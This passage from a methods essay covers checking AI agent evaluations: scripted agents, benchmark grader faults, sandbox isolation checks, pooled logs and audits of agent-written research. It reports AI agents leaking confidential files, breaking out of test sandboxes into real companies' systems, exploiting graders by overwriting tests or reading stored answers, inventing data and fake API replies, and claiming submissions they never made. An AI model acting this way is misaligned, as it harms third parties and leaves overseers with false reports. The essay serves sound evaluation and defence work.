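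Suppose one transcript from the office experiment shows the agent writing "nobody will notice" and then emailing a confidential file. This shows that the agent can do it, and the rate of 12 in 100 shows that it was not a one-off. The group cannot tell from either why it happened, or whether the rule against it had any effect.

To find out, the group could run the same tasks without the rule. If the agent then sent confidential files in 13 of 100 runs, the rule would have made almost no difference, and the agent might not be connecting the rule with the file. If the agent sent them in 60 runs, the rule would be preventing most cases, and the group would want to know what was different about the remaining 12. The group could also give the agent an equally quick way to finish without the confidential file. If the forbidden emails stopped, that would suggest the agent had been sending them to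 save effort.

A single transcript can still be important. Kirgis and colleagues say a few confirmed incidents may be enough evidence when the purpose is to find dangerous actions. For example, UK AISI accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. This one incident was enough reason for UK AISI to strengthen its security, but it is weak evidence of how often models would do this, especially on tasks they can solve.

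## Testing the pipeline with scripted agents (2025 and 2026)

Teams that read transcripts find faults only after paying for the runs, as Kapoor and colleagues did with their τ-bench scaffold. A *scripted agent* can find some faults earlier and at almost no cost. It is a fixed program that takes the model's place, and the team works out its correct score in advance.

If a scripted agent gets an unexpected score, the model can't be the cause, so the team looks for a mistake in the harness, the environment, the grader or the script. A correct score shows only that the pipeline handles that one behaviour correctly. A grader that passes every run would also give a perfect script full marks, so the team needs a second script that should score zero.

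The office group could use the five kinds of script below. For each run, the group would need to record whether the agent finished the request and whether it sent a forbidden email.

| Script | What it does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | answers each request by the slower, permitted route | 100 requests finished, no forbidden emails |
| Do-nothing agent | stops immediately | no requests finished, no forbidden emails |
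| Biased policy | always emails the confidential file | 100 requests finished, 100 forbidden emails |
| Canned replies | return a fixed series of model messages, one with a malformed tool call | the scaffold handles the malformed call as intended, and the log shows it |
| Planted violation | in one run, pastes a confidential file's text into an outside email | the grader flags that run and no other |

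### Reference solutions and do-nothing agents

A *reference solution*, also called an oracle, should complete every task correctly. If it fails, either the task is broken or the grader rejects correct work. For the office group, its success would also show that each task can be completed without breaking the rule. Otherwise the agent could only break the rule or fail, and a forbidden email would mean something different from one sent to save time.

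*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who build and use agent benchmarks, and one of its items is a reference solution. The checklist covers *task validity* (an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested), *outcome validity* (the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded), and reporting. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

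They rated six of the ten benchmarks as having a reference solution, but they also describe ways to pass four of those six (τ-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench and SWE-bench Verified) without doing the work. This can happen because a reference solution tests only whether the grader accepts right answers, not whether it rejects wrong ones.

A pass also applies only to the environment as it was when the check ran. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites. Some of these changed after its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. OSWorld had no automatic reference solution, but rerunning one before each evaluation would probably have exposed the broken tasks.

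A *do-nothing agent* stops as soon as it starts, so it should fail any test of ability. Zhu and colleagues ran one on the airline tasks in τ-bench, and it scored 38% (19 of 50 tasks), while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In those 19 tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to look up the ticket and refuse, but the grader checked only that the database had not changed. The do-nothing agent scored 6% on the retail tasks, which include fewer impossible requests. Zhu and colleagues also tried a script that returned the whole database as its answer. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because in a few tasks the grader only searched the reply for a piece of text.

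The GPT-4o agent may have solved many of the 31 possible tasks, even though its overall score of 35% was below the trivial agent's 38%. It could have lost marks on the impossible tasks by making changes it should have refused. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would show whether this happened. Without them, an overall score near 38% is weak evidence of ability. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had published a result for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

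An agent that does nothing or refuses all work gets the best possible score on a safety measure. The office group therefore has to publish the share of requests finished alongside the share of forbidden emails.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much various faults could affect scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | a do-nothing agent scores 38% |
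| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | agents can overwrite the tests | an agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | for one kind of attack, the grader checks that a command appears in a log but not that it ran | scores 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | the tests use too narrow a range of inputs | scores 31 points too high |
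| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | websites changed | one agent's score 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much undeserved credit a script could get, and real agents may have gained much less. The other three figures come from real agents' work. These experiments are also better evidence than the checklist ratings, which can be too high. For example, τ-bench got full marks for having no known weakness in its implementation, although a do-nothing agent could pass more than a third of its airline tasks.

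### Policies that are wrong on purpose

A *biased policy* follows one bad habit in every task. It tests whether a benchmark can distinguish that habit from good judgement. If a policy that always gives the same answer scores well on every task, a model's high score may mean only that the model has the same habit.

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, made a set of such scripts a condition for starting their experiment. In their benchmark, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an agent must measure how a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs heating experiments and fits a simulator to the results. In about 30% of tasks, nothing is wrong with the simulator. In others, it is too coarse or lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. For each property, the agent reports a range meant to contain the true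 value with 95% probability.

The score for a range is its width plus a penalty if it misses:

interval score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance from the range to the true value)

Here l and u are the base-10 logarithms of the lower and upper ends of the range, and the distance is measured on the same scale. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, and a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A narrow range that misses the true value, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

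Before they ran any model, Weston and colleagues ran scripted policies on a set of development tasks and required them to finish in a fixed order. These were some of the checks:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| A script that knows the truth gets a better interval score than a careful one, which beats a naive one | 0.009, 0.018 and 1.54 |
| A careful script chooses useful experiments more often than a random one | 1.00 and 0.11 |
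| A script that always rejects the simulator scores under 0.2 when the simulator is sound | 0.0 |
| A script that always blames coarse numerics names the cause correctly when they are at fault, and wrongly when physics is missing | 1.0 and 0.0 |
| With both faults present, a script that corrects only the numerics gets a worse interval score than one that also allows for simulator error | 1.884 and 0.904 |
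| A script that compares the simulators on offer picks the right one more often than a script that keeps the first that fits | 1.00 and 0.83 |

Every check passed. The script that always gave the numerics as the cause got full marks on one kind of task and none on the other, so a model that does well on both kinds can't have done so by always giving that answer.

The last row is less reassuring because a lazy strategy, keeping the first simulator that fits, was right five times out of six. A model could therefore get most of those tasks right without comparing anything. Readers can see this only in the values the team published, because this check counts as passed just as the much more decisive ones do.

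One family of tasks had no check of its own. It used the same missing physics as an earlier family but asked for the properties in different words and for a more distant prediction. Weston and colleagues reasoned, fairly, that the earlier checks had already covered the physics. But scripts don't read their instructions, so no scripted policy could have shown whether the new wording would confuse a model. In the office experiment, every script could also pass even if the rule about confidential files were ambiguous.

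### Canned replies

Some scripts act on the environment directly, for example by moving files, and so skip the part of the scaffold that reads a model's messages and carries out its tool calls. To test that part, a team can write the messages in advance and have the harness treat them as a model's replies. Inspect includes a mock model for this purpose.

The office group might script an empty reply, a refusal, a reply with a misspelled tool name, and a closing message that says an email was sent when the email tool was never called. It could then check that the scaffold handles each one as intended, that the log records it, and that the grader scores it correctly. Scripted replies can also test the step and time limits, which a short reference solution may never reach.

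Scripted agents test only the messages that someone thought to write for them. The scripted policies in SciResearch-Eval had all passed, yet two faults appeared when Weston and colleagues ran newer models. One involved the harness's limit of 600,000 input tokens per agent. When an agent reached the limit, the harness gave it one last turn and removed every tool from its list except the one for submitting an answer. With Claude Fable 5.2, the tool list couldn't be changed once the model's reasoning was part of the conversation, so for that model the team kept the full list and refused every call except the submission.

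The other fault was harder to notice. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, ran out of budget in 33 of 198 runs and did not submit. In 16 of those runs it wrote that it had submitted. The team reran all 33 with twice the budget, and 22 ended in a submission. On the tasks with missing physics, the share of ranges that contained the true value rose from 93% to 99%. Most of the apparent drop in the model's performance at its highest setting was therefore due to the harness.

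A script would probably not have revealed either problem, because it doesn't write reasoning that fills the budget. A team still needs a few development runs with each real model after the scripts pass. When one of those runs fails in a new way, the team can save the model's messages as canned replies and test later versions of the harness against them.

### Planted violations and decoys

The most direct way to test a grader that detects bad behaviour is with a *planted violation*, in which a script does something forbidden and the grader should flag it. In the opening example, a script sent a confidential file to an outside address in five runs. If the grader is a fixed program and the five emails differ only in the recipient, this is one test repeated five times. The group would learn more by planting different violations, such as sending the file under a new name, pasting a paragraph from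 it into an email, and copying a figure from a confidential spreadsheet.

Tests for code have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues describe a SWE-bench problem about missing values in two columns. The benchmark's test removed values from both columns in the same rows, so it passed a repair that still failed when only one column had a missing value. Running the test on a deliberately incomplete repair would have exposed this. Software engineers call the general method *mutation testing*. They introduce small errors into a correct program and check whether its tests fail.

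Testing a grader also requires *decoys*, which are harmless actions that resemble violations. In SciResearch-Eval, Weston and colleagues first used a keyword search to count how often agents identified the missing physics. By that count, Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 33% of its conclusions, but two language models that later judged the same conclusions did not both find a diagnosis in any of them. The search had counted any mention of the missing effect as a diagnosis. Testing the search on a planted correct diagnosis would not have revealed this fault, but testing it on a conclusion that mentioned the effect only to rule it out would have.

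Even varied plants give limited assurance when there are few of them. If a grader catches all *n* of *n* independent plants, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for five plants and 22% for twelve. Reducing it to 1% takes 299 plants. The formula also assumes that the plants resemble real violations, which is hard to ensure because agents may break a rule in ways the team did not imagine.

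### Scripted results with an honest label

A table of results from scripted agents can look just like one from real agents. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) avoids confusion by labelling the scripted scores "not agent results".

Banks check the statistical models they use to decide whom to lend to, and ordinary software can already find some of the faults. If a bank compares an agent's work with purely manual work, it may credit the agent with finding faults that the software would have found anyway. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes crediting an agent only with finding faults that the software doesn't report, and also recording false alarms and unnecessary requests.

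To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit model, with five planted faults and 14 decoys. The software reports three of the faults. Five scripts then played the agent:

| Script | Cases right | Faults found | Faults found beyond the software | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the author's model answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | none |
| Repeats the software's report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | none |
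| Also asks for more evidence every time | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Also reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 decoys flagged |
| Also accepts whatever the developer says | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false claims endorsed |

The four flawed scripts get identical scores on the usual measures, cases right and faults found. The new measures distinguish all five scripts and show that four of them add nothing to what the software detects. In a further test, Ahmadi Achachlouei added another automatic check to the software. The script that repeats the software's report then rose from 4 to 5 cases right, although the script itself had not changed.

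The same author wrote the cases, the scripts and the rules for judging them, so the perfect score in the top row only confirms that the scoring program works as designed. It is not evidence that an agent can do this work. Ahmadi Achachlouei calls the exercise a known-answer test of the metrics, states in the abstract that no language-model agent has been evaluated, and concludes that it remains open whether any real agent adds anything. Without those statements, someone could quote "6 of 6" as an agent's accuracy. The files behind such a table also need to be labeled as a known-answer test with no language-model agent.

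The paper also reports that three earlier versions of the test pack passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 checks) despite containing nine kinds of defect between them. In one case, the program meant to compare two implementations never ran one of them, so every comparison passed. In another, the program meant to detect altered files repaired them without reporting it.

Ahmadi Achachlouei recreated the nine defects as 16 deliberate faults. The current checks catch all 16, but three got through until the author wrote checks aimed at them. Three reworded hints at the correct answers still pass all 64 current checks, so a person has to look for such hints. The number of checks passed is therefore a poor guide to a pipeline's quality, and a description of what each check is meant to catch is more useful.

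### Checking that the environment is sealed

An isolation check runs a script that tries to reach things the agent should not be able to reach, and the check passes if every attempt fails. Some of those things are part of the test itself, and simple scripts could have tried to reach them in SWE-Lancer and KernelBench. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files in it without the password. KernelBench ran the correct program before the agent's and left the correct answers in GPU memory, where the agent's program could read them.

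A suspiciously high score can also be a sign that agents can pass without carrying out the intended attack. When Zhu and colleagues ran trials of CVE-Bench, agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly because they were on the same network as the server. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this direct access.

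The most serious failures of isolation affect systems outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test systems connected to the public internet, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) also reports.

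The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. The incidents involved six runs. In a later, wider search, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and found no others as severe. The company says carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

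The misconfiguration also makes the models' behaviour harder to interpret. If a model attacks a real company because its instructions say everything is simulated, that does not show it would attack one knowingly. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That explanation is less convincing for the four runs by Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

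These cases suggest how to design an isolation check. The script should run on every machine the agent can use during a test, since the open connection in Anthropic's case was on machines that the models accessed as part of the exercise. It should start the same way as a real run, because a separate test set-up may have different network settings. The team should also run it on a machine that does have internet access, because a broken script could report every route as closed. The team can then compare the results with the prompt and stop the evaluation before it begins if the model is told it has no internet access but the script connects.

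Passing an isolation check shows that the routes the script tried were closed when it tried them. Such a check would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, in which, according to Anthropic, models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, so teams also need to monitor network traffic while the agents run. Isolation checks also don't help when the access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI had given the model access on purpose, so a script would have found the open connection that the testers intended.

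## Keeping checks and trial runs out of the results (2026)

Every scripted check leaves a log, so if the office group runs its reference solution, do-nothing agent and biased policy on all 100 tasks, it has 300 logs before it runs any model. Each contains a task, a transcript and a score. Development runs add more logs, and those also contain the real model's name. A program that averages every log in a directory will include all of these logs in its result.

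### What the International Network recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. It recommends tagging each log with the run's purpose (debugging, development or final test), its settings and its relation to other runs. A debugging run can use a real model or a script, so readers cannot tell from the debugging tag alone whether a model produced the score.

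Evaluators should begin with small runs on part of the data to check, before spending much money, that the harness is saving its logs and that the results are roughly as expected. The Network suggests alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works, and only then starting the full run. If a few early results fall well below the developer's published scores, the provider may be serving a faulty version of the model.

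Alongside the logs, evaluators should record the model version, provider, code commit and all settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules. If a second model does the grading, they should keep its logs too. The evaluation should have its own version number that shows whether a change altered the design, made a smaller adjustment or fixed a bug. When evaluators change a prompt or setting, they should note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record the configurations they discarded.

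The guidance also asks evaluators to divide the test items into three sets:

| Set | Use | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | trying things by hand and reading the answers | 2 to 5 items |
| Tuning | choosing prompts and settings | 70–80% of items |
| Evaluation | the reported result only | 20–30% of items |

No item may appear in two sets, and nobody should look at the evaluation set during tuning. According to the International Network, reporting results on items already used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

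The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves agents out of its formal scope because scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability raise further problems, but tags, version numbers and separate data can be used unchanged in the office experiment.

The suggested percentages apply less well to the office group. They suit an evaluator who wants to find the best a model can do, which may take a lot of tuning, but the office group wants to estimate a rate. If it kept only 24 of its 100 tasks for evaluation and saw three forbidden emails, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 31%, compared with 7% to 20% for 12 in 100. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items usually matters more. The office group could therefore write 30 extra tasks for development and keep all 100 for the reported runs. It would also have to make sure the extra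 tasks weren't near-copies of the 100, because tuning on a request about one supplier's price list is partly tuning on the same request about another's.

### What pooling does to a rate

Suppose the group has expanded its planted violations from five scripted runs to 20. The agent sent a forbidden email in 12 of its 100 runs, and the scripts did so in all 20 of theirs, as intended. If the analysis counts every log, the result is:

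(12 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 32 / 120 = 26.7%

The correct figure is 12%. The mistake can't be detected from a confidence interval. The Wilson interval for 32 in 120 runs is about 20% to 35%, which excludes 12% because the calculation includes the scripts as more runs of the same agent.

In general, if *n* runs of the agent have a rate of *p* and *k* scripted runs have a rate of *q*, then:

pooled rate = (n × p + k × q) / (n + k)

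Including scripts that never break the rule lowers the rate. If the group had pooled 100 do-nothing runs with its results instead of the planted violations, it would have reported 12 in 200, or 6%. If it had pooled the planted violations, the do-nothing runs and the reference solution runs, it would have reported 32 in 320, or 10%. This last error may be the hardest to catch because 10% is so close to the correct 12%.

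Pooling can also create an apparent difference between two models. If a second model also sent 12 forbidden emails in 100 runs, but only the first model's directory contained the 20 scripted logs, the first model would appear more than twice as likely to leak files.

### Safeguards for the office log

The group could protect its results in five steps.

1. *Require a purpose for every run.* The harness refuses to start a run until someone has marked it as a check, a development run or a reported run. There should be no default, since a forgotten label would then put the run in whichever category the default named. The group should also choose the purpose before the run starts, so that nobody can turn a disappointing reported run into a development run afterwards.

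2. *Give each script its own model name.* A programmer who puts a script in the model's place may leave the old settings alone, and the log will then say that example-model-2026-05-01 sent the confidential file. A name such as script-planted-violation avoids this. It also allows a simple test, because any log marked "reported" with a name beginning "script" must be wrong.

3. *Store the three kinds of run separately.* The analysis then reads only the directory for reported runs. People copy files into the wrong place, however, so the purpose and the model name must also stay inside each log.

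4. *Make the analysis stop when something doesn't fit.* It should reject a log with no purpose, a script's name, a task from the development set or a different code commit from the one the group fixed for the final runs. The last two tests matter because a development run has the real model's name. The analysis should also compare the number of logs with the number of runs planned. It should stop with an error instead of skipping the odd log, because silently dropping a real run would change the rate too.

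5. *Publish the checks in their own table.* The office group's table could say "planted violations flagged: 20 of 20", under a heading that makes clear no language model took part.

The group can test the fourth step by adding an untagged log and a mislabelled script to a copy of the results. If the analysis still produces a percentage, the safeguard does not work.

Purpose tags come from the Network's guidance, and Ahmadi Achachlouei's paper on bank models already labels its scripted scores "not agent results". The other steps, and the details of all five, are inferences from how the pooling error happens.

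Researchers can draw too strong a conclusion even from a correctly labelled check. *Taming Scylla* (Villmow, 2026) introduces a framework for comparing seven set-ups of Claude Code, from a bare prompt to one with every tool and helper agent switched on. It reports a trial in which each set-up had to write a program that prints "Hello, World!". Villmow labels these results "dryrun" and would have discarded them if the simplest set-up had failed. All seven set-ups scored between 0.943 and 0.983 out of 1, at costs between $0.065 and $0.247.

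This trial was a pipeline check, though it used a real model. It shows that the framework runs and can record differences in cost. The paper also presents it as demonstrating that a more complex set-up does not always improve quality. It is weak evidence for that because, as Villmow points out, there is little room to improve a "Hello, World!" program.

### Choosing among development runs

Development runs are harder to keep out of the results than scripts, because they do measure the model. Suppose the office group tries ten wordings of the agent's standing instructions, with 100 runs for each, and the agent has a 12% chance of sending a forbidden email in each run, whatever the wording. By chance, the highest of the ten observed rates will average about 17%, and the lowest about 7%.

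A group that wanted a striking result could publish the 17%, and a company that wanted to reassure its customers could publish the 7%, both without inventing a number or mislabelling a log. New runs of the chosen wording on fresh tasks would give about 12% again, so the evaluation set has to stay unused until the wording is final.

Agents that do research make such selections too. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. When the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested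 two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which carry out a study from hypothesis to paper, for four faults, including choosing results after the fact. They found several faults of varying severity and recommend that journals require the records behind a paper as well as the paper.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means writing down the research questions and the analysis before collecting the data. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations. Its version has evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model they will test. Drafting a report is useful because evaluators have to decide what each empty cell in its tables will contain.

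For the office experiment, the plan would specify the model, the tasks, the number of runs, the wording of the instructions, the grader and how to handle crashed runs. It would also set one main reporting rule, because the group's log supports four defensible answers between 12% and 20%, and a group that chooses after seeing all four may pick the one it likes best. Readers would also know from the plan how many runs to expect, which they can't learn from a rollout card alone.

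Readers get this benefit only if they can see the plan and confirm its date. An internal plan can still stop a team from fooling itself, but it gives outsiders little more than the team's word.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in agent-written papers back to result files. They set the thresholds for its strict mode before anyone had labelled a number by hand, so the labels could not have influenced the thresholds. They could therefore combine two samples, in which people agreed with the program on 51 of 56 numbers and 27 of 29, for a total of 78 of 85 (92%).

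They chose two more lenient modes after looking at some of the labels, then fixed the settings for those modes and drew a new sample to test them on. They also disclose that, after labelling had begun, they stopped the program from treating the agent's own paper as evidence for the numbers in it. This correction did not change the results on the half of the first sample set aside for testing.

There are good reasons not to fix everything beforehand. Some of the most useful findings in agent research come from patterns nobody expected. For example, UK AISI noticed the refusals only when it read failed runs, and a strict plan might have left them uncounted. Early in a project, a team also may not know enough about an agent's behaviour to write a sensible plan.

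People who look for many patterns will find some by chance. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons between two identical agents at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The team can still report a pattern it found by exploring, provided it says so and gives the number of comparisons it made. It can then write a plan and test the pattern on new runs, as Itkin did.

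Urgent safety problems are an exception. A team that finds its agent attacking a real company's systems should fix the problem straight away and does not need a preregistered repeat to justify the fix.

### When an agent runs the experiment

An agent that does its own research can produce a pipeline check and a supposed result in the same session. Programmers often follow the good practice of testing an analysis on made-up data before the real data are ready. This becomes a problem when the agent cannot get the real data and puts the made-up numbers in its report.

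In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. The execution logs showed that it often did this after its code had failed to run, and it continued even when instructed not to fabricate results.

Human reviewers mostly read the papers and noticed results that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 where random guessing should give about 0.5. The language model graders could also see the code, and they caught more cases. The 80% often quoted from this paper is eight of ten projects, as counted by language models rather than people, and its 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. The model tested is also old by now, so the figure should not be used to describe current agents.

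*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could not honestly complete. In one, a file of sensor readings contained column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and recommended a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. In another task, the agent had to call a particular model but had no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake reply, with a message number and usage figures, and reported its analysis as if the call had succeeded. A log that contained only this reply would appear to show a real model call.

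Yang and colleagues then ran seven models three times each on three tasks with missing data. One version of the prompt told the agent never to stop because of errors or missing data, and the other left out that instruction.

| Outcome in 63 runs | Told never to stop | Without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Used synthetic data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Used it without saying so | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

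Telling agents to finish at all costs barely changed how often they made up data, but it made them much less likely to admit it. A team that gives this instruction can therefore expect less honest reports. These rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary research. The paper's detailed tables show that GPT-5.2 never generated synthetic data in these runs, so the abstract's claim that all seven models did is overstated.

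Yang and colleagues judged 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) across the full benchmark of 33 tasks to be misconduct. Their more widely quoted figure of 34.2% also includes poor work that did not amount to misconduct. They labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how often two labellers agreed.

### Audits of whole papers

Other teams have compared finished papers with the files behind them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write 39 computer-science papers, and two of the researchers checked every paper by hand. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reports an audit of 96 collections of agent-written research code. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, and had nine agents attempt each one.

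| Audit | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | numbers in the paper that do not match the agent's output | 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code, 77% by Kimi Code |
| *Beyond the Text* | a paper's claims that disagree with its code | 28 of 96 collections |
| Lee and colleagues | failing any one integrity criterion | 114 of 135 papers |

These rates measure different things, and none is a rate of invented data alone. Of the 28 faulty collections in *Beyond the Text*, one had results typed directly into the code and none had a fabricated dataset. More often, the code did something different from what the paper described, or test data had leaked into training.

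The figure of 114 is so high partly because a single failure is enough for a paper to be counted. Each paper faced about 18 integrity criteria on average, and agents failed about 20% of these tests. Some failures were small, such as claiming ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The results also depended on which model did the judging. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

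Agents also differ widely in how often they pass the integrity check, which a single rate for "AI-written research" would hide. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

Reading the paper alone is a poor way to find such faults. Zhang and colleagues also used an automatic reviewer that saw only the papers. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave human submissions to a leading conference. Yet almost a third of Claude Code's papers contained numbers that did not match Claude Code's output.

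### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined what kind of error caused the failures in *Into the Unknown*. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, and 211 of these numbers were reported results. The right source did not support 53 of the results. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files, and these might have come from a calculation that the agent did not save. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that such mismatches made up 81% of the unsupported results.

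In some cases, agents reported the result of a single run as the average of several, or the older method's score as the new method's. One paper said a quantum circuit had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 that was actually a configuration setting.

As in the office group's pooling mistake, the number in these errors is real, but the report misstates what it measures. Searching the files for the number will not expose the error. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed.

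Their program instead compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the result files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches well enough and better than all ten. The program accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 19.

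However, the program certifies only about 23% of results, and people could trace most of the rest. An uncertified number is therefore a reason to look at the files, not evidence of misconduct. Much of this tracing would be unnecessary if the agent's software attached a run identifier to every number as it was calculated.

### Preventing placeholder results

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an automatic reviewer that flagged a lack of ablation studies, which test a method with one part removed. The writing agent often made up the missing studies, and the review score rose. An explicit ban in capital letters did not reliably stop this unless the agent also had enough information about the real experiments.

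Checks outside the agent's control seem more promising. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test called EviBound in which an agent working from prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only after the researchers built verification into the system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, specify in advance which code, comparisons and files each stage of a project must produce. When they audited their own system, between 3.6% and 16.7% of accepted claims still disagreed with their sources, code or experiments, a lower rate than for three other systems.

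*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a report on using agents in the earth sciences, describes two rules that any team could copy. After failed downloads, agents had put random numbers in variables named like a climate model's output. A program now scans the agents' code for this pattern and stops the work if it finds it, as it has already done. The project also bans synthetic substitutes for real data, so a tool that cannot reach its data source must return a failure that identifies what is missing.

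A complete ban on synthetic data would be too strict for a team whose agents need it to test their code. Such a team could let agents create synthetic data only through a tool that marks every file as a check, and have the analysis reject marked files when it calculates a reported result. The harness should write these marks and the purpose tags itself, because an agent that can make up a model's reply could also mislabel the file.

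## Finding out which model answered (2025 and 2026)

A log can contain nothing but genuine replies and still credit them to the wrong model. The *requested model* is the one a researcher names in a call, and the *served model* is the one that in fact produces the answer. Even without a silent update or a serving fault, they can differ because of:

- *substitution*, when a company that sells access to one model answers with another, usually a cheaper one
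- *routing*, when a service between the researcher and the provider decides where to send each request, and may send only some of them to the requested model
- *safety fallback*, when safety software stops the requested model from answering and a second model answers instead.

Providers can switch models without being dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may switch models to save money, but may also redirect requests because the right servers are busy. Whatever the reason, a researcher only needs to keep the response if it discloses the switch, and otherwise has to infer the model from its answers.

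### Unofficial sellers in 187 papers

Researchers who can't afford a leading model, or who live where its developer doesn't sell it, can often buy access from an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services *shadow APIs*. A shadow API sells access through its own accounts and doesn't disclose where it sends requests. The definition excludes services such as OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, which document where they send requests.

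The team started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences. It found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, it found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The code in these projects kept the official model's name and changed only the address that received the request, so checking the name in the code would not reveal the shadow API.

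Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, given the prices and regional restrictions. But individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the paper was written, so nobody can now test which models they served.

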